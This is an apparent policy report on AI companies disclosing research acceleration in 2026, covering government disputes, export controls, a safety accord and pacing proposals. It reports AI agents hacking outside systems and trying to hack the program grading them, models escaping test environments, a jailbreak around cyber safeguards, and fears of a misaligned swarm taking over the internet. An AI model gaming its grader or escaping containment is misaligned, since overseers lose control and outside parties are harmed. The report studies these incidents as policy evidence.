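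On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain military functions, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case. The September ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling against the much more dangerous boycott by contractors still stood. Anthropic told the court that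 the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but it may not have needed to, since a threat can work even when its legal basis is weak. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth only had to make the threat credible enough to change a company's behaviour, and other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. An administration's general dislike of regulation also gives companies little protection. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, wrote that the threat was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, though it came from an administration that had promised to cut regulation.

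Anthropic's dispute with the military is strong evidence that an AI company can reasonably fear the state, but much weaker evidence that the company should hide its acceleration. The dispute was about how the military could use a model it already had, so Anthropic could have kept its acceleration multiplier secret and still had the same conflict.

### How acceleration could bring the government in

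A company that keeps quiet for fear of a takeover expects news of its acceleration to lead officials to conclude that its future models will be much more powerful than its current ones. Officials would then see military value or danger in those models, or both. The subject would move from technical staff to cabinet members, who would ask lawyers what they could do. Finally, the government would use one of its legal tools, or threaten to.

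Officials who see AI mainly as valuable will want access to it and will use priority orders and contracts to get it, while those who see it mainly as dangerous will want to limit it through export controls or a halt. A company that publishes a high acceleration multiplier may provoke both kinds of intervention.

A government will be more tempted to stretch existing laws if it expects AI acceleration to compress several years of progress into months. If it expects slow progress, it can wait for Congress to write a suitable law.

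The early part of this chain is plausible. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they have seen no credible account of how the present light-touch approach could last. The Pentagon dispute also fits. Officials fought over the terms because Claude was useful to the military, which was already using it for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations.

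The last steps are less certain. Officials may not understand what a multiplier means, or may discount it as salesmanship. In *AI 2027*, White House officials are unconcerned by a doubling or tripling of research speed. Officials can also act on a false belief. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability between states depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever its real capabilities. Mueller is writing about attacks on a rival country's AI projects, but his point also applies to a government's view of its own companies. If officials overestimate a company, a modest true figure would calm them more than silence would, as it would with rivals.

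### Hiding, briefing and appealing

The same fear of a takeover can lead a company to hide its acceleration from everyone, brief only the executive branch, or call publicly for rules.

Hiding AI acceleration makes sense if officials are unlikely to find out in time and would probably intervene if told. Suppose a company thinks that briefing the White House carries a 20% risk of a takeover. If it says nothing and officials find out anyway, they may feel deceived, and the risk might rise to 60%. If they never find out, the risk is zero. Silence is safer only if the chance of discovery is below one in three, because 60% of one third is 20%. In general, silence is safer only if the chance of discovery is less than the takeover risk after a briefing divided by the takeover risk after a discovery.

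These percentages are invented, but the comparison shows what a company's decision depends on. Silence is safer for a few months than for a few years, and with a small team than with a large one, because a leak is less likely. A larger speed-up makes officials more likely to intervene after a briefing, but it also makes discovery more damaging if the company stays silent.

A private briefing makes sense if the president can protect the company as well as threaten it. Kokotajlo expects companies to brief the president privately, because a leak is less likely to alarm a president who already knows. A company can also use the briefing to steer officials toward the response it prefers, such as help with security, before anyone else suggests alternatives. Congress and the courts cannot object to an arrangement they do not know about. This secrecy helps a company while it has the White House's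 support, but leaves it with few allies if it loses that support.

Anthropic has tried something like this. A column by Ross Douthat, quoted in New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026), describes how the company previewed its Mythos model to the government and selected companies before releasing a version with safeguards. The preview did not prevent the June order. This case is a weak test of the strategy, though, because Anthropic was already in a public fight with the same administration, and it was previewing a model rather than briefing officials on acceleration.

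A company might instead call publicly for rules if it expects the government to act eventually and would rather have Congress decide how. A law can bind competitors too, so the company does not lose ground by accepting limits. It can also restrain the executive. Rozenshtein argues that if Congress had set rules for military uses of AI, the threat against Anthropic would never have arisen. A company that already faces hostility from the White House has even more reason to look for support elsewhere, which is hard to do without telling people why the matter is urgent.

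Anthropic has also taken this route. Besides publicising its acceleration, it has promoted a draft bill on advanced AI. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) describes the bill as having regulators block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company that drafts a rule can propose what triggers it, and a threshold for releases does not by itself restrict internal deployment, where research is automated. A company could therefore sincerely want such a law and still keep its fastest work outside it.

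Public appeals can also increase demand for a state takeover. Warnings about AI can help a company argue for rules, but Ackerman, a national security journalist, uses them to argue for confiscating Anthropic. He cites an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and the resignation of the researcher's colleague, who accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

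Companies can combine these strategies. An executive might tell the White House the acceleration multiplier, tell Congress that progress is fast, and tell the public only how much code AI writes. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a company calling for regulation has told them everything, but they can at least ask whether it has given Congress the same figures as the White House.

### Whether avoiding a takeover makes anyone safer

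An executive who hides acceleration from the government can claim to be protecting the public. The usual argument is that a government with exclusive control of very powerful AI could use it to escape elections and courts, or could discard the safety work that slows a project down. The Pentagon dispute makes both worries more concrete. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The government demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on these uses and tried to cut it off from its suppliers when it refused. Officials would not have had to negotiate with anyone if the government had owned the company.

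The appeals court's majority instead saw a danger in the company's power. It took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The dispute also raises a question about democracy, because voters can remove a president who uses AI badly but have no vote on a private company's usage policy. A company that concealed its acceleration from elected officials would be making an even larger decision on the public's behalf.

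Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American government would get involved by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave the most powerful military technology in history to a startup. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a military chain of command with constitutional checks was safer than a chief executive with few checks. He also thought a government project with a secure lead over China could slow down when safety required it. He imagined something closer to a defence contract or a joint venture than an outright purchase of the companies, with the core researchers working at a secure site.

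Ackerman also wants the state to take control, but for nearly opposite reasons. He wants the American left to take AI away from the few rich men who own it, without compensation. He calls this a question of sovereignty and thinks the Defense Production Act could be used to do it, which is legally doubtful now that the act's power to requisition property has lapsed. His stronger argument is that people outside the companies cannot see whether they are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating to raise money. Every year of silence makes this complaint more persuasive, so a company that keeps quiet to avoid public ownership may strengthen the case for it.

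Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, reach a similar conclusion more conditionally. They note that the founders of both companies said they could be trusted to develop AI for humanity's benefit, and argue that market incentives then captured each company in turn. If so, private control offers no lasting protection for safety work either.

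Aschenbrenner and Ackerman would probably disagree about how much the public should know. Aschenbrenner's project would keep research secret to protect it from spies, so citizens might learn less about acceleration than they do now. Ackerman objects to private control partly because the public cannot see what happens under it. Public ownership would not automatically solve that problem, because governments classify their own weapons programmes.

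Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, compare the risks more systematically, rating a national project in which the United States races for dominance against a continuation of today's light regulation. They judge the risk of losing control of AI to be high in both. They rate misuse by criminals and terrorists as less of a risk under the national project, because fewer people can get hold of the models, but war and the entrenchment of bad rulers as greater risks. They name "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures such a project would have to avoid. These ratings are judgments, and their institute favours an international halt over either option. If they are right, keeping the state out does little to prevent loss of control, the danger that most worries AI safety researchers, though it may reduce other risks.

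Fear of a tyrannical government can be a real safety reason for keeping a company independent, but it is a poor reason to hide acceleration from everyone. Legislators, judges, journalists and voters are best placed to prevent one branch of government from gaining exclusive control of the technology, and they cannot do this if they don't know it is close. A company with this fear should be especially wary of briefing the president privately, since that would inform only the office most able to abuse the information. If the company avoids telling any institution that could check the company itself, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it is protecting its own freedom of action.

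### Running a seized laboratory without its staff

A government that seized an AI company might gain little of value, because the researchers could resign and take their knowledge of how to build the next model with them. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises a related argument by the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote in March that nationalization would give America's competitors the lead. Cowen argued that private companies built the strongest models, while governments have usually failed at large, advanced software projects.

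AI research automation could weaken this defence. In June, Cowen wrote again about relations between the companies and the government in a Marginal Revolution post on the export order, *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. The AI commentator Andrew Curran replied, and their exchange raised the question of whether automated research would let a government run a seized laboratory without its staff. If AI could do the research, mass resignations would no longer be much of a threat. Officials would need the model weights, the code, the computing power and a few people who knew how to direct the system. The government could use the well-established part of the Defense Production Act to give the laboratory priority for cloud computing.

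This was still a long way off in August 2026, when people were closely involved in about three quarters of Anthropic's research and development work. A government that took over the company without its staff would have lost much of what made it fast.

The situation could change quickly, because AI's share of the work had risen steeply since the spring. In *AI 2027*, a laboratory with a multiplier of 10 that lost its remaining humans would still improve its algorithms about five times as fast as it would without AI, which might be enough for a government that wants fast progress. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates why losing a few experts may matter less as the multiplier rises. Safety could suffer more than speed, because the departing staff would include people who know how the model has misbehaved and which of its test results to distrust.

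A company that fears seizure therefore has a particular reason to be careful about disclosing the share of research that AI does alone. Officials can judge the laboratory's value from the multiplier, but they can use that share to judge how far they could run the laboratory without the people who built it. The company would want to stress how much its research still depends on human judgment, and its motive to exaggerate that dependence would be strongest just as the dependence was disappearing.

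## What followed when companies announced acceleration in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic's chief executive asked governments to limit the pace. If the fear of a race is well founded, rivals should have raced harder after these announcements. If the fear of a state takeover is well founded, the US government should have tried to take control because of the acceleration.

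The year is only a partial test, because nobody can know what would have happened if the companies had said nothing. In the same months, Anthropic also released models that were unusually good at hacking, AI agents broke into outside systems, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. A rival or an official could have been reacting to any of these.

### The June report

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which gave figures on how much code Claude wrote and how much more the company's staff produced. The paper also described experiments from which a rival would learn more about what automation can do. In one test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs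 four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measure progress by how much of the gap they close between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

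Claude was weaker at judgment. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked what Claude would have done next. Mythos Preview had a better idea than the researcher 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good move, Claude models did better only about 20% of the time. A competitor who read this would have learned that AI could carry out experiments extremely well but still needed people to choose them.

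Many people did not read Anthropic's announcement carefully. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) wrote that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months earlier. Anthropic had warned in a footnote against reading the number as a real-world training speed-up. An official who relied on Goldstein's summary would have reacted to a far larger acceleration than the company had announced.

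Along with the warning, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company alone would mostly change which company was ahead. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, presented this as a call for a global pause.

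### Public ownership and the Commerce order

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, blamed AI executives for the growing appeal of public ownership. As Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to give the government a half stake in the AI companies. Sacks opposed it and warned that nationalization would speed up the fusion of corporate and government power. But he was so annoyed with executives who had hyped the risks of AI without explaining its benefits that he could "almost support" the bill.

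Sanders had argued for his bill in the *New York Times* on 1 June, three days before Anthropic's report, so the bill was not a response to the report, although the sequence looks like the takeover fear coming true within a day. Sacks gave as his example the predictions of mass unemployment that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had begun to take back, and was not complaining about news of faster research.

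Part of the push for a government stake came from a company. According to Ma, Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. By June 2026, officials and executives were discussing whether companies might voluntarily hand over some shares, with the returns funding, for example, household dividends. Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies" and would like AI better as a result. Sanders wanted control as well as money, and his bill would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. Still, both proposals were mainly about who should benefit from AI, and a company could not have prevented them by hiding its progress multiplier.

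A week later the government did take drastic action against Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the company launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter restricting access to that model and to Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, and the rule covered its own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the company could not block foreign nationals alone at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

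Commerce cited two legal grounds, neither of which concerned how fast Anthropic was doing its research. One was a power to put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the other was a rule about exports that might end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers doubted that either ground covered what Commerce did. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that Commerce used a rule about particular countries to cut off foreigners from every country, and that a person who sends a question to a model never sees the technology behind it.

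The reported trigger was also about hacking. According to public reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards that let users reach the models' full cyber abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said that the government gave it no specific details, but it too understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

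On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, Anthropic had added more safeguards first. This suggests that officials were not worried about acceleration, since better protection against hackers does not stop a company from using its models to build better ones.

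Anthropic's report may still have contributed. It came out eight days before the order, and officials who had just read about AI building itself might have been quicker to take a cyber warning seriously. But they had other reasons to be nervous. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking abilities, and the company was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody outside the government can tell how much each of these influenced the order.

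The order does show how little warning a company might get. The government used one confidential letter, on doubtful legal authority, to take a leading company's best models away from customers around the world. It also briefly barred some of the company's own researchers from using them without a licence. A security crackdown can therefore slow AI research automation even when officials are concerned with something else. A company could have avoided such an order only by hiding what its models could do, which is hardly possible once it sells them.

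Other companies had reason to draw a different lesson, that they should talk to officials first. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer launched new models after previewing their capabilities to the government. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names officials knew. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for this, so the company might have cooperated anyway. Officials got an early private look at the new models, but not necessarily at how fast the company's research was going.

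### The September essay and the White House accord

Calls to slow down grew over the summer. In July, employees of AI laboratories petitioned for a slower pace. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, and Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on the same subject.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This was stronger language than Anthropic had used in August, when it estimated the overall speed-up at less than twofold.

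Amodei's second reason for alarm was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

The essay proposes three steps, though Amodei does not insist on their order. First, companies would bring in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

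Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught people little about dangerous AI. Current models can do these things, which makes them worth studying. Amodei believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

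From then on, the public argument for slowing down depended on both acceleration and a security failure, so anyone who responded to Amodei could have been responding to either.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

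- Companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may automate its research or requires it to tell anyone its progress multiplier. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord calls for outside assessment, but an auditor could meet that requirement without the access an employee has.

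The accord has no means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to pause AI development. But the signatories left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law, and Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

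Security incidents explain the accord better than acceleration does. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Three signatories had recently disclosed that their models got out of test environments or into other people's systems, and Anthropic alone had reported four such cases. The accord's commitment on hacking directly addresses them.

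| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Set up voluntary cooperation with companies on new models | Innovation and security |
| 5 June | Trump floated a public stake in AI companies | Sharing the profits; making AI more popular |
| 12 June | Restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign military-intelligence use; a way round cyber safeguards |
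| 30 June | Lifted the restriction | Added safeguards |
| 29 September | Signed the accord with six companies | A run of security incidents |

Officials do not always give their real reasons, so the table cannot rule out that acceleration worried them privately. If it did, the September meeting was a good opportunity to act. Five leading AI developers attended, and the head of one had just publicly called for limits on the pace. The president instead asked them to police themselves. This is fairly good evidence that announcing a speed-up of this size does not lead this administration to seize or halt a company within a few months.

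Officials' calm in 2026 is weak evidence of how they would react in other circumstances. Trump wants American dominance in AI and dislikes new rules, and a president with other priorities might have reacted very differently to the same news. The speed-up was also still modest, and officials may respond only when AI makes research many times faster, as in *AI 2027*. Congress could become more active too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

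### How much Anthropic slowed down

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the development of the most advanced models more generally. The essay describes what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

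Amodei proposed a waiting period as the speed limit. After a company finished a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own. Its researchers would have to keep using older models during the wait, which would delay the next round of AI-assisted improvement.

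Goldstein estimates that new models appear about every four months on average. Fourteen days is about a ninth of that time, and 60 to 90 days is half to three quarters of it. Progress would slow by less than these fractions because people and older models would keep doing research during the wait.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used a computer model to estimate how much a wait would delay automation. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five. These are medians of wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland generously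 assumed that it would apply to every small improvement in a model.

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

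Lifland's model, by contrast, predicts that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The two claims are compatible. A company that starts training six weeks late can lose ground to its competitors, but its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the eventual model benefits from that work. The pause can therefore slow the company's overall progress by much less than six weeks.

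Outsiders also cannot tell what Anthropic would have done without the pause. In a forum discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and was going to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the original schedule and is willing to talk.

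Anthropic's decisions about staff are more convincing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work. It was also moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company loses research labour for much longer than six weeks this way, and the moves would be difficult to fake in front of so many colleagues.

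### Whether rivals raced harder

Some of what rivals did after June looks like cooperation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists OpenAI among the companies that want to pace. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already expressed support for a joint pause. The six companies in the accord promised to keep meeting, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described AI developers as "moving together as one". Even China, the main foreign rival, became slightly more cooperative. In the November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

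None of this is an agreement about speed. Companies can share safety standards and audit their controls while they automate research as fast as possible. Amodei noted in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. The companies therefore risked little by saying they were willing to slow down together, since they could not easily do it.

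There are also signs of continued racing. According to Basu, OpenAI introduced several products on the day of the accord that were meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. That same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Yet Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

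These signs are weak evidence of the effect of Anthropic's announcements. Companies plan large product launches well in advance. The safety warnings at OpenAI came months before its models began hacking outside systems, and OpenAI had reported such an incident by early August. So the haste probably began before Anthropic's June report, or at about the same time. The haste shows that OpenAI was cutting corners under competitive pressure, but not pressure from learning Anthropic's figures.

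Release dates are not much better as evidence. If a rival moved staff and chips into AI research automation in June, the results might first show in a model released months later. A rival could also speed up its internal research without releasing anything sooner. The clearest evidence would be a change in the share of computing power that goes to automated research, or in the time a company spends on safety tests before using a model internally. Companies keep most of that information private, and Google's statements about its own acceleration conflicted with each other.

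Anthropic's products also complicate the comparison. The company launched Fable 5 five days after publishing *When AI builds itself*. A competitor that worked harder that summer may have been trying to match a model its customers could now buy, rather than responding to a report about Anthropic's research. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in November, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that kept quiet about its acceleration but continued to release the best models would still put pressure on its rivals.

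The leading companies also had little to learn from the announcement, because they were automating their own research. Some of them may still have raced a little harder because of the June figures, in ways outsiders can't see. The news could have mattered more to smaller companies and foreign governments, which had less experience of automation.

The events of 2026 rule out, at most, a dramatic reaction. No leading company openly abandoned safety work because Anthropic was speeding up, and five of Anthropic's fellow signatories were willing to appear beside its chief executive and promise more oversight. But a modest increase in racing could have produced much the same events.

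### Marketing, or a bid to write the rules

Some critics, including those covered in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, thought Anthropic's warnings were advertising. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asks whether the June report was more "marketing hype and bluster", and suggests its real message was that faster development needs more computing power. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a warning that a product might become uncontrollably powerful implies that it is already very powerful.

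Investors did not seem to mind the warnings. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After Amodei announced the training delay in November, the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as Nolan reports rumours that weekend, dismissed by some experts, of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the rise makes it harder to argue that caution must be sincere because it costs the company money.

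Others suspected Anthropic of wanting to write the rules for its own industry, a form of regulatory capture. In August Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. A permit system can favour large companies over smaller competitors that cannot afford the paperwork. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This answers the claim that rules would cripple AI, but not the suspicion that Anthropic wants to write them.

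Amodei addressed these accusations in the September essay, mentioning "hype" and "regulatory capture" by name. He replied that Anthropic had warned about risks and argued for regulation from the start, and had tried to put caution before speed. In November he added that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

The details of the November proposal are a better defence of Anthropic than its account of its own motives. Amodei proposed that any federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the law should not excuse a company from paying for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted to capture the rules would probably ask for nearly the opposite, a single weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. The proposed speed limit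 would also apply to Anthropic.

Amodei still recommends a longer wait for everyone than Anthropic observes alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the law would require. Amodei could fairly say that a company that waited 90 days by itself would fall behind less careful rivals. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic gets most of the credit for slowing down while accepting only a small part of the delay. The published facts fit both explanations.

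Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic from the opposite direction to Sacks. Amodei defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz accepts that this can happen, but thinks even the best practices are badly inadequate and that Anthropic also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. On this view, raising the multiplier does much more harm than publishing it.

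The accusation of marketing also makes it harder to learn from the reaction in 2026. A rival that dismissed Anthropic's figures as a sales pitch had no reason to race harder because of them, and an official who did so had no reason to intervene. They may therefore have held back because they didn't believe the figures, rather than because acceleration didn't alarm them. They could react much more strongly to a figure that an independent evaluator had confirmed, or to a much larger speed-up that they could see for themselves.

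## How each motive distorts what outsiders see

Rivals and officials who read Anthropic's figures in 2026 had to decide how far to trust them. Knowing that a company has reasons to skew its figures helps only a little. A reader also needs to know which figures it would skew and in which direction, and that depends on whom the company is worried about.

A company that worries about a race wants its rivals to underestimate how fast it is progressing, and whatever misleads them also misleads the public. It can still be frank with a government that keeps the secret. If this were the only motive, the public would underestimate the company's pace and the government's estimate would be about right.

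A company that worries about a takeover would understate the acceleration in its confidential reports as well, so both estimates would be too low. It would also be more careful about wording. Customers and investors expect to hear that AI makes staff productive, so silence would look odd. The safest course is to describe AI as ordinary software that people direct. The company might say that engineers approve every change to its code, which could be true even if AI chose the experiments, wrote the code and interpreted the results. A company that feared only a race would have more reason to call its productivity gains disappointing, since that might discourage rivals from investing.

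The table lists predictions of what each motive would lead a company to do, not records of what companies have done. The last column covers the opposite incentive, to exaggerate acceleration.

| Evidence | Company fears a race | Company fears a takeover | Company wants to impress investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Holds back the models that best show the speed-up | Holds back models with military uses | Announces models early |
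| Benchmark scores | Leaves out tests of AI research | Leaves out tests of hacking and of unsupervised work | Picks the tests on which it has improved most |
| Staff statements | Stops staff from discussing speed | Has staff stress human judgment | Encourages stories of dramatic gains |
| Hiring | Keeps advertising research jobs | Cites its headcount as proof that people do the work | Presents job cuts as proof of automation |
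| Computing power | Hides how much goes to automated research | Credits progress to bigger data centres | Credits progress to AI |
| Safety thresholds | Puts its estimate just below the line | Does the same, and disputes what counts as crossing | Says it is about to cross |

### Releases and benchmark scores

Most outsiders judge a company by the models it has released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so METR could compare them with public ones. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about an hour and a half at 80%. It reports that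 METR judged the internal models probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and three to four hours at 80%.

The difference at 50% means little, because the public figure alone could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. The difference at 80% is more convincing, because the internal models could probably handle tasks at least twice as long, and the top of the range for public models was only two hours and 40 minutes.

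A gap like this can come from ordinary testing before release, and a steady gap doesn't hide acceleration for long. If every model comes out four months late, outsiders see the true pace of progress four months late. They misjudge the pace when the delay changes. Suppose a company is moving at twice its old pace, and over one year its delay grows from two months to eight. That year's releases then cover only six months of internal work, which at double speed equals a year of progress at the old pace, so the public record shows no acceleration. If the company later releases its newest model, outsiders will see a sudden leap and may attribute it to a single breakthrough.

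Including Anthropic's unreleased models moderately raised the estimate of its acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for one of the company's models gave an estimate of about 1.7 times the old pace, which rose to about 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline because, as Brinsa explains, it knew when most employees had got access to each. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodically assessing whole companies is a more promising way to judge the risk from misaligned AI than assessing single models at launch. Company-wide assessments would also show acceleration that can't be seen from launch dates.

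Estimates of acceleration based on benchmark scores depend on what the company's progress is compared with. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks. METR's estimate that includes models from every developer is much lower, at 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

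If the earlier scores were too low, the recent rise looks steeper than it was. A company that understated its models' abilities for years and then stopped would seem to accelerate even if its pace had never changed.

METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already get most of the answers right and further improvement hardly raises the score. A company that wanted its progress to look slow could keep publishing accurate results on saturated tests.

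### Staff, hiring and computing power

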